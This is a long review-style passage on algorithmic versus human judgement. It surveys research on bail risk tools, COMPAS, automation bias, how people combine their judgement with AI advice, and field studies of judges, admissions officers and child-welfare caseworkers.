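Meehl used the example of a broken leg to explain when a person should overrule a good formula. The formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a particular night, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should disregard that prediction.

A broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles whether the professor will go to the cinema, but it is so rare that data on past trips would probably contain too few cases to include it in a formula. A feeling that the professor looked tired is weaker evidence, because tiredness is only loosely related to staying at home. Tiredness is also common, so a researcher could add it to the formula and test whether it helps.

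Most facts about a claimant fall somewhere between the broken leg and tiredness. Proof that a claimant had three addresses because of the house fire is close to the broken leg, while a caseworker's sense that the claimant was evasive is much closer to tiredness.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that professionals who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An office could record the reason for each override and later check which reasons were good. Reasons that came up often could then become inputs to the formula.

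### Bail decisions in New York

The older studies mostly compared predictions, but judges make decisions and may have aims besides predicting well. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to address this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), using data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges at bail hearings to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this from information the judges also had, such as the charge and criminal record, and tested it on cases they had held back from training.

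Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and those defendants failed to appear 56.3% of the time. To test whether the judges knew the risk and accepted it, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with stricter ones, who heard similar cases because cases were assigned almost at random. If judges ranked defendants well, the additional people jailed by a stricter judge would be the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release. The extra detentions by the second most lenient fifth of judges, compared with the most lenient fifth, could all have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did.

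In a simulation using New York data, jailing the same number of people but choosing those with the highest predicted risk reduced failures to appear in court by about 25%. The city could instead have jailed about 42% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear in its New York results, so its headline claim of 25% less crime is easy to misread.

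The judges also seem to have been inconsistent, like the caseworker with the noisy ratings. The researchers trained another model to predict whether a judge would release each defendant. Releasing defendants in order of their predicted chance of release gave much better results than the judges' own decisions. Whatever else the judges noticed in the courtroom seems to have made their decisions worse on balance.

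### What the jailed defendants would have done

As with rejected job applicants, nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this from the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released. The estimates are wrong if judges jailed people for good reasons that weren't in the data.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants whose files look alike. She releases 700, and 140 of them (20%) fail to appear. If she had released all 1,000, the failure rate could have been anywhere from 14% to 44%, depending on how many of the 300 she jailed would have failed to appear. A more lenient judge with 1,000 similar defendants releases 900, and 220 fail to appear, which narrows the range to between 22% and 32%. This implies that between 80 and 180 of the first judge's 300 detainees would have failed to appear, a rate of 27% to 60%. That is higher than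 the rate among those she released, so she had noticed something that wasn't in the file. A researcher who assumed a 20% rate for her detainees too would have missed this.

Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have seen. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used the same New York data but relied on bounds of this kind and tested each judge separately. He allowed judges to differ in how much they disliked jailing people and in what they had noticed in court. He also let a defendant's race affect a judge's preferences, but assumed that some other characteristics, such as a record of missing court dates, mattered only as evidence of risk. At least 20% of judges made decisions that no such preferences or private information could explain, though the other 80% did not necessarily predict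 well.

The errors were concentrated among defendants at very low or very high risk, because judges responded too little to the difference between them. Rambachan estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who made these errors. Replacing them only for these defendants gave results at least as good as the judges' own, and up to 20% better on a worst-case measure that combines failures to appear with detentions. Replacing them in every case could make results up to 25% worse on a similar measure, depending on how much weight is given to avoiding detention. The same judges may therefore need to defer to the algorithm for some defendants and not for others.

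Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether an algorithm is fair. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could reduce the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) estimated that an algorithm trained on New York data would recommend releasing white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The two results are compatible because an algorithm can reduce the inequality in judges' decisions without eliminating it.

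### COMPAS against people recruited online

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, the tool used in the Loomis and Rodriguez cases, with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each person 50 short descriptions of real defendants that gave their sex, age, current charge and number of adult and juvenile offences. The participants were right 62% of the time about whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

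Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the earlier experiment's design had helped its participants. Participants had seen only the most useful facts and were told after each case whether they were right, which judges rarely find out. They repeated the experiment with 645 people and four sets of cases, and gave feedback to only some participants. On the original cases the result was much the same, with people given feedback right 64% of the time and COMPAS right 65% of the time.

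The tools did better than people on other tasks. When predicting arrests for violent crime, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for participants who got feedback and 60% for those who didn't. But only 11% of the defendants were later arrested for violent crime, so predicting that nobody would be arrested would also have been right 89% of the time. A better test is how well people and tools rank defendants by risk. In one set of cases with 15 facts about each person, the half whom participants rated riskiest contained 58% of the eventual reoffenders. The figure was 74% for an established checklist called the LSI-R and 80% for the researchers' own statistical model.

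*Psychological AI* still cites the original result as showing that COMPAS can't predict more accurately than poorly paid online workers. That claim is too broad given what Lin and colleagues found. Their result also has limits, because none of their participants was a judge. Every description contained only standard facts, so participants had no chance to spot a "broken leg", an unusual fact that would justify departing from the formula's prediction.

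### How well anyone can predict a life

A formula can predict better than people do and still predict poorly. The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, tested how predictable lives are given a lot of data. It used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on the families, collected by the time the children were nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and material hardship.

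The best models explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. At 20%, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average for everyone (√0.8 is about 0.89). The best models were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables chosen by an expert.

The challenge shows that thousands of variables and sophisticated methods may add little accuracy. It had no human forecasters, so it can't show that a social worker would have done better. An office that buys a complex tool should compare it with a four-variable formula as well as with its staff, especially since claimants would find the short formula much easier to understand and dispute.

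### Arrests and crimes

Researchers can count only the outcomes someone has recorded. COMPAS studies usually count arrests, although courts care about crimes. Suppose 30% of people commit a crime in each of two neighbourhoods, but police arrest half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other, so the arrest rates are 15% and 7.5%. A formula that rates people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky will look accurate, and a judge who treats both groups alike will seem to ignore useful evidence.

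*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that adding more data to a model, such as someone's location, can improve its predictions of arrest while making its predictions of crime less accurate. The usual test, which compares predictions with arrests, would then favour the model that is worse at predicting crime.

This problem affects the New York research less because failure to appear is close to what the law required judges to predict. But a failure to appear might be recorded the same way whether the defendant fled the state or missed a bus.

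### Language models as assessors

Grove and Meehl counted a method as mechanical only if its predictions were exactly reproducible. A language model whose ratings vary from one run to the next doesn't meet this definition, so its users can't assume it has the advantages of a formula. An employer could average ten ratings to remove some of the noise, but the average would still depend on how the instruction was worded.

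Some of the inconsistency is systematic. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 models pairs of CVs with a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, then swapped the names. All the models favoured women's names overall, and most also tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt, though that order should have no bearing on a hiring decision.

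In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than similar men, and Black men lower than similar white men. These differences could change someone's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Human recruiters are not obviously better. When Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to large US employers, applicants with distinctively Black names were about 2 percentage points less likely to hear back. Newer models have since replaced the five An and colleagues tested, so an employer would need to test the model it uses.

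Models can also rank people well but give misleading probabilities. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested language models on predicting facts such as income from census data. The scores were highly informative but badly calibrated, and models trained to follow instructions tended to be overconfident.

Essays usually have no later outcome to check scores against, so researchers compare models' scores with those of human graders. In a 2024 study of about 13,000 school essays, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang found that GPT-4o scored essays about 0.9 points lower than human graders did on a six-point scale, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American pupils. A school could correct the overall gap by adding 0.9 points to every score, but Asian American pupils' scores would still average about 0.2 points below those given by human graders.

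The most favourable result comes from interviewing. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs whom a recruitment firm had randomly assigned to a human or an AI interviewer. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after a month. This reverses the division of labour in the 1941 electroshock study, in which people supplied the impressions and a formula combined them. The hiring result supports using the software to gather evidence, but the experiment didn't test whether the software should choose whom to hire.

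Language models can use interviews and letters, which a points formula could not. A model's prediction might therefore reflect the broken leg if somebody had written it down. But few studies have compared models' and professionals' assessments of the same people with what later happened to those people, the comparison that made the earlier evidence convincing.

### From accuracy to deference

When a formula predicts more accurately than people do, it satisfies the main premise of the track-record argument for deference, which is that the source is right more often than the person who might defer to it. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, generalize from such comparisons to a "Golden Rule" that formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts who use the same evidence. The rule therefore doesn't cover a caseworker who knows a decisive fact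 that the tool lacked.

Professionals often say there is nothing to argue about because they use both judgement and formulas. Grove and Meehl reply that decision-makers must still choose how to combine the information. If the formula favours parole and the psychiatrist opposes it, the board can't follow both. Their reply is strongest when there are only two options, but a welfare office can telephone the claimant before it decides. It could also add the caseworker's rating to the formula and test whether the rating improves the predictions.

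Predicting what someone will do also differs from judging whether they have broken a rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* found that people label the same item differently when asked whether it has a factual feature than when asked whether it breaks a rule. Someone might agree that a dog in a photograph looks aggressive but not that it violates a building's ban on aggressive dogs. Models trained on the factual labels gave significantly different verdicts from models trained on people's judgements about the rule. A tool could therefore be very accurate about the facts of a case and still be a poor guide to what a fair-minded official would decide.

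Kleinberg and colleagues likewise say that their figures are not meant to suggest that algorithms should make bail decisions, and they expect courts to use such predictions as aids. They calculated their simulated gains by assuming that someone acts on the ranking, so a court's actual gains would depend on what judges do with it.

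## Laboratory experiments on how people use automated advice

An accurate prediction improves a decision only if the decision-maker uses it well. Researchers test how well people use predictions by asking volunteers to judge a series of cases and giving only some of the volunteers automated advice. Some of the advice is wrong, and the researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how far the advice changes people's judgements and whether it makes those judgements more accurate.

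Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, ran a typical experiment with 554 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Courts had released all of these defendants, so Green and Chen knew the outcomes. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the predictions of a statistical model about as accurate as COMPAS.

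Both groups judged the same defendants, so Green and Chen could calculate how much the model influenced people:

influence = (estimate with advice − estimate without advice) ÷ (model's prediction − estimate without advice)

If people put a defendant's risk at 30% on their own and at 42% after seeing a prediction of 50%, the model's influence is 12/20, or 0.6. It would be 0 if they ignored the model and 1 if they copied it. The average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the model more weight than their own view.

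Green and Chen also scored each estimate for accuracy, with 1 as a perfect score. Participants averaged 0.756 without the model and 0.786 with it, but the model alone averaged 0.807. About 64% of the people who saw its predictions scored lower than it did, so they would have scored higher by copying it, as the track-record argument for deference implies. They couldn't easily have known this, since 25 cases are too few to judge a model by. Participants' opinions of the model's accuracy had no significant relation to how accurate it was on their cases, and the more confident participants did slightly worse.

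### Automation bias, aversion and appreciation

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. On the monitoring part of the task, students with the aid did worse than students without it. They made omission errors, missing events that the aid failed to announce. They also made commission errors, following the aid's wrong instructions even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A caseworker makes an omission error if she overlooks an obvious problem because the software raised no flag, and a commission error if she stops a benefit because of a flag that the payroll record disproves.

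Researchers have since found automation bias in fields including aviation and healthcare. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of drug prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable.

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported an apparently opposite tendency, which they called algorithm aversion. Their participants chose between a model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person. The researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

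In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described "algorithm appreciation". In one of their experiments, 88% of participants chose advice from an algorithm over another person's. Sele and Chugunova suggest in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024) that the figure was so high partly because the algorithm was almost perfect.

These results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after seeing it fail, while those who had seen no results were indifferent or preferred the model. People also tend to trust their own judgement over anyone's advice, so someone may prefer software's advice to a stranger's and still prefer her own judgement to either. Studies of automation bias test whether people notice when advice is wrong in a particular case. Even someone who generally distrusts a tool can miss an error if she doesn't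 look for it.

The same person can also rely on a tool both too much and too little. Suppose a tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a caseworker follows three-quarters of its recommendations without being able to tell which are correct. She rejects 20 correct recommendations and accepts 15 wrong ones. She is right in 65 cases, 15 fewer than the tool. Telling her to trust the tool less would make her accept fewer wrong recommendations but also reject more correct ones. To do better than the tool, she has to recognise which recommendations are wrong.

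### Judging defendants, pupils and job applicants

Green and Chen's participants responded differently to the model depending on the defendant's race. When the model rated a defendant as riskier than people did on their own, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When it rated a defendant as less risky, its influence was almost the same for both groups. Participants also raised the model's estimate in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants.

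Much of the second difference seems to come from double counting. Participants raised their risk estimates for people with many earlier arrests, which the model had already taken into account, and Black defendants had more earlier arrests on average. The overall effect was small. Where the model's rating was the higher one, it raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a gap that was statistically significant in one analysis but not in another. The model improved accuracy by a similar proportion for both groups. Still, testing a tool on its own for bias would not detect a disparity that arises when people use it.

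A score can also change how much risk people will accept, although officials who introduce one usually expect it to affect only predictions of risk. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this expectation with 2,140 laypeople, who made simulated decisions about pretrial release and government home improvement loans. They compared people who believed a case carried the same risk, so any remaining difference in their decisions had to come from how they weighed that risk.

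Participants who saw a score became more sensitive to increases in risk when deciding on release, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loans task, they became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. Neither change is very large, but no one had decided that the government should lend less. An official who uses a score as an instrument may therefore still let it influence the ethical part of her decision.

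Sele and Chugunova tested whether people catch a tool's worst mistakes. They asked 292 people, just over half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, to predict how well American pupils had done in a maths test. The participants saw nine facts about each pupil and an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. They knew the two sources were equally accurate on average. One group had to accept the estimates, while the other could change them.

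The group that could make changes was slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points instead of 17.4, but felt more confident in its predictions. Its members changed 60% of the worst quarter of the estimates and 64% of the others. When they changed a bad estimate, they changed it by less. This was true whether the estimate came from the model or from a person, so it is not specific to automation.

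The participants had no more information than the model. When the model was badly wrong, the pupil's profile was probably misleading, so it would have misled the participants too. The experiment is good evidence that a reviewer who sees only a tool's inputs is a poor safeguard against its errors. It is much weaker evidence about a caseworker who has spoken to the claimant and learned something the tool's inputs leave out, such as a house fire.

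In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. Without AI advice, people selected candidates from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose its members up to 90% of the time, according to a summary in *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models.

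The 90% figure is the highest the study found, and the candidates had similar qualifications. A recruiter with two equally good CVs has little reason to reject a recommendation, and might reject more of them if the recommended candidates were clearly worse. But recruiters often have to choose between similar candidates. No single choice would look wrong, so a recruiter would probably notice the bias only by looking at many decisions together.

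The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepared for governments, also warns that relying on AI tools can encourage automation bias, though it describes the evidence as early.

### When people and software do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the tasks were decisions, and people nearly always made the final choice. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much performance usually varies.

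People working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. If performance follows a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better one's results alone.

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, exceeding people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and her colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the design and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks.

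| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Formulas usually predict what people will do at least as well as professionals can, so many automated assessments are probably more like the hotel reviews than the birds. If the explanation is right, a person reviewing those assessments would predict better with the tool than without it, but could still do worse than the tool alone.

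The comparison is strict because researchers identify the better performer after the experiment, whereas an office would have to do so in advance. Picking the higher of two uncertain measurements also tends to exaggerate how good the better performer is. Where law or ethics requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with people alone.

A newer analysis by the same team found much the same pattern with generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the results. They covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies had tested the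 AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody caught.

### What predicts deference

People differ in how readily they defer, but general attitudes to technology seem to explain little of the difference. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Milella and Cabitza, 2026) surveyed 610 people in Italy, most of them under 26. One question was whether someone falsely accused of a crime would rather face a judge, a jury or an AI that calculated the probability of guilt.

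Trust in automation was the most consistent predictor of willingness to defer. Its strongest correlation, with support for replacing human judgement or experts, was 0.26, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation in people's rankings. People who cared more about respect for authority were slightly less willing to have an AI judge a criminal case. Milella and Cabitza accept that such small differences may not matter in practice.

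The survey ended in January 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. It recorded what people said they would do in hypothetical situations, so an office couldn't use it to pick out staff who would check a tool properly. Someone who says she distrusts automation may still accept a wrong flag at the end of a long day.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the advice. Agudo and colleagues tested this by asking 150 people to rate the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases, using witness testimony and a fictitious AI's ratings. They based the procedure on RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalonia to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials see the tool's rating and then confirm or modify it. The AI in the experiment was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

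In the third case, the AI's rating was wrong. Of the people who judged before seeing it, 66% were correct, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. After the first group saw the rating and could revise their answers, only 43% were correct, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the group that had seen the rating from the start.

Withholding the advice also made people less accurate when the advice was right. Only 35% of people who judged without it got both of the first two cases right, compared with 63% of those who had seen it. Assuming that people were equally likely to be right in each of these two cases, and that their answers were independent, those who judged without advice were right about 62% of the time across all three cases, and those who judged after seeing it about 65%. So the remedy makes most sense where following a wrong recommendation is much worse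 than rejecting a correct one, as when an office is deciding whether to stop a family's benefit. It also takes longer, because staff have to judge every case twice. An office could save time by using the procedure only for its most serious decisions, and it could have a second person look at cases where the first judgement and the tool disagree.

Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference. In the newer analysis, people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations, but this result comes from comparing different studies and may reflect other differences between them.

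An explanation can raise average accuracy without helping people spot the tool's mistakes. If it leads the caseworker in the earlier example to follow 90% of the tool's recommendations instead of 75%, she will be right in 74 cases instead of 65, but she will also accept 18 wrong recommendations instead of 15.

The content of an explanation seems to matter. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct. In later studies, people made better decisions when they saw comparable examples, and they relied on language models more appropriately when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. A caseworker can do little with the statement that "number of addresses" raised a score. If the tool links to the address records, she can check whether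 they belong to the right person, though this takes time.

The 2024 analysis also found no significant effect from showing how certain a tool is, though an average across such different experiments could hide cases in which it helps. Calibrating a confidence percentage takes work, and showing inflated scores like Rotterdam's could be worse than showing none.

There is less evidence about accountability. In a follow-up published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. An office could easily make people accountable for the wrong thing. For example, if staff have to justify overriding the tool but not agreeing with it, agreeing becomes safer for their careers. Reviewing a random sample of all decisions would avoid this, but it takes staff time.

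Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having a person repeat the tool's whole judgement. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone was 0.22 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work. For example, a welfare office could let software choose which files to open and have caseworkers find out what happened. This would not help people whose files the software wrongly passed over unless the office also checked some files at random.

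### From online volunteers to professionals

Most of these experiments used laypeople who had never made such decisions. Green and Chen argue in their later paper that the results may still apply to professionals, because judges have many of the same cognitive and racial biases as laypeople, and experience doesn't seem to protect financial professionals from being primed to think about risk. They also cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthy one.

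Professionals may use automated advice better than laypeople because they know which facts matter, or worse because they are too confident in their own judgement. Logg and her colleagues found that experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range risk scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

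Experiments also differ from the workplace. A volunteer has only the facts on the screen, while a caseworker can telephone the claimant, ask a colleague or request another document. The caseworker may also have 40 more files to get through and a manager who notices how often she disagrees with the tool. Volunteers can earn a small bonus for accuracy, but they never have to face someone whose benefit they have stopped. Experiments also tend to include many errors so that researchers can study them. A third of the AI ratings in Agudo and colleagues' study were wrong, and people may be less alert when a tool fails only once in a hundred cases.

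Short experiments also can't show how people change as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated use. They divide a tool's total effect into its immediate effect, when someone first uses it, and a habituation effect, the change that comes from having used it before. If a tool raises a caseworker's accuracy by 5 percentage points at first but habituation later lowers it by 7, she ends up 2 points less accurate than she would have been without it, even though the results of a trial covering only her first day would have favoured buying the tool.

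Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect", which compares people who lose a tool after using it for some time with people who never had it. This comparison could test whether officials who rely on scores forget how to judge cases themselves. Green and Chen's first experiment took participants 20 minutes on average, far too short for a caseworker's skills to fade.

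## Field studies of judges, caseworkers and admissions officers

In its 2021–22 admissions cycle, a highly selective US university showed its admissions officers a score for each of 19,545 applicants and randomly selected which of two models supplied each score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement to test whether the particular score shown influences professionals making real decisions, a situation that laboratory experiments on automation bias can only approximate.

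### Two scores for the same applicant

Both models used the university's past decisions to predict an applicant's chance of admission, which officers saw as a score from 1 to 10. One model was trained on a single earlier year and the other on two. They were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and those scores differed by about two points on average. Lee and colleagues used this predictive multiplicity to avoid the unfairness of giving some applicants a score they knew to be worse, since either model's score was defensible.

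When the models disagreed, about 4.4% of applicants got in if officers saw the higher score and 4.0% if they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1, so it could easily be due to chance. An effect at the top of that range would still matter to an applicant, raising a 4% chance of admission to about 5%.

Many of these applicants had little hope of admission whatever the officers saw, which could hide an effect. Lee and colleagues therefore looked separately at applicants whom at least one model had scored 9 or 10, roughly one in ten of whom got in. The admission rates they list for this group work out at an advantage of about half a percentage point for the higher score, again well within chance. (They report half a point in the other direction, which seems to be a sign error.)

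Every applicant had a score, so the experiment doesn't show whether using scores changed admissions. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests, and it introduced the scores to help officers decide which files to read early and avoid overlooking strong applicants. If the scores led officers to read low-scoring files less carefully, or to favour the kind of applicant their predecessors had admitted, admissions could have changed a great deal while the two randomly chosen groups still looked alike.

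Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether officers gave the score little weight or relied on it but ignored small differences. Admission rates rose steadily with the score, which is why they call the scores "consequential inputs". But a model that predicts officers' decisions well would produce the same pattern even if no officer looked at its scores.

The data also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The officers saw a single number, which their managers described as a rough guide to where to focus. Virginia Tech announced in 2025 that it would pair human essay readers with an AI-supported scoring system, which sounds much closer to a second marker. Officers might find an essay grade harder to disregard than a 1-to-10 score for a whole application.

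### Adding a recommendation to a score

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail, for anyone rated low or moderate risk. It made no such recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges were already receiving a prediction of each defendant's risk, and the method of calculating it stayed the same.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk ones. The policy also required judges to look at the predictions, so part of the rise may have come from judges who had not done so before. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80% of cases. After adjusting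 for the other 20%, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could have seen without a recommendation that these defendants were low-risk.

Albright argues that a recommendation changes who gets the blame. If a judge frees someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state advised it. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought it reflected what the legislature wanted.

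The reform helped defendants less than these figures suggest. In an earlier study, Megan Stevenson found that it changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. In a 2019 paper that Lee and colleagues summarise, Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation with harsher conditions when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white, so their discretion widened the racial gap in detention.

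### Sentencing in Virginia and a bail trial in Wisconsin

Supporters of risk assessment often hope it will make decisions more uniform and keep all but the most dangerous people out of prison (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018). Virginia gave its judges risk scores for felony sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, so the tool mostly shifted prison time from low-scoring to high-scoring defendants. An earlier version of the paper reported that judges seemed to use the scores less as the years passed.

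Virginia's judges also tended to be lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Whether this was a mistake depends on what sentencing is for. Youth makes reoffending more likely, but many people think it also makes an offender less blameworthy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence may believe the forecast and still think a long sentence would be unjust.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool that adds up points for nine risk factors. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported that showing the judge the assessment had little overall effect on bail decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that when the tool's recommendation differed from the court's decision, the recommendation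 tended to be harsher. The trial covered only one judge, so it is weak evidence about how other judges would respond.

### Judges who overrule the tool

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city and found that 90% of the judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The algorithm recommended detaining about 16% of defendants, but judges released more than half of them. Judges also detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing.

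A judge may override a tool because she is more lenient than its designers. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the tool would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Suppose a judge frees 100 people the tool would have jailed and jails 100 it would have freed. Her overrides help if the people she freed are less likely to miss court or face a new arrest than the people she jailed would have been had they been released.

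Most judges made outcomes worse when they overrode the automated assessments. Overrides increased missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

Defendants released against the tool's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than low-risk defendants released in line with it. The rate for the low-risk group was probably around 14%, so roughly seven in ten of the people judges released against advice appeared in court and were not rearrested. A judge who remembered those cases might well think her overrides were working, when she could have released just as many people with fewer missed court dates or rearrests by following the scores.

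The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often and for similar defendants. They differed in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the worse judges put more emphasis on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones said they considered mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. Court records also showed that the worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

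Each judge had only about 600 cases on average, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are too imprecise to measure any particular judge's performance reliably. A court would therefore have trouble identifying the best 10% of judges and letting only them override the tool. It could more easily teach all its judges which additional facts are worth considering.

### Child protection workers in Allegheny County

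Caseworkers have a better record. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores families reported for possible child abuse or neglect, and workers decide which to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9%. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with updated county data and reached the same main conclusion.

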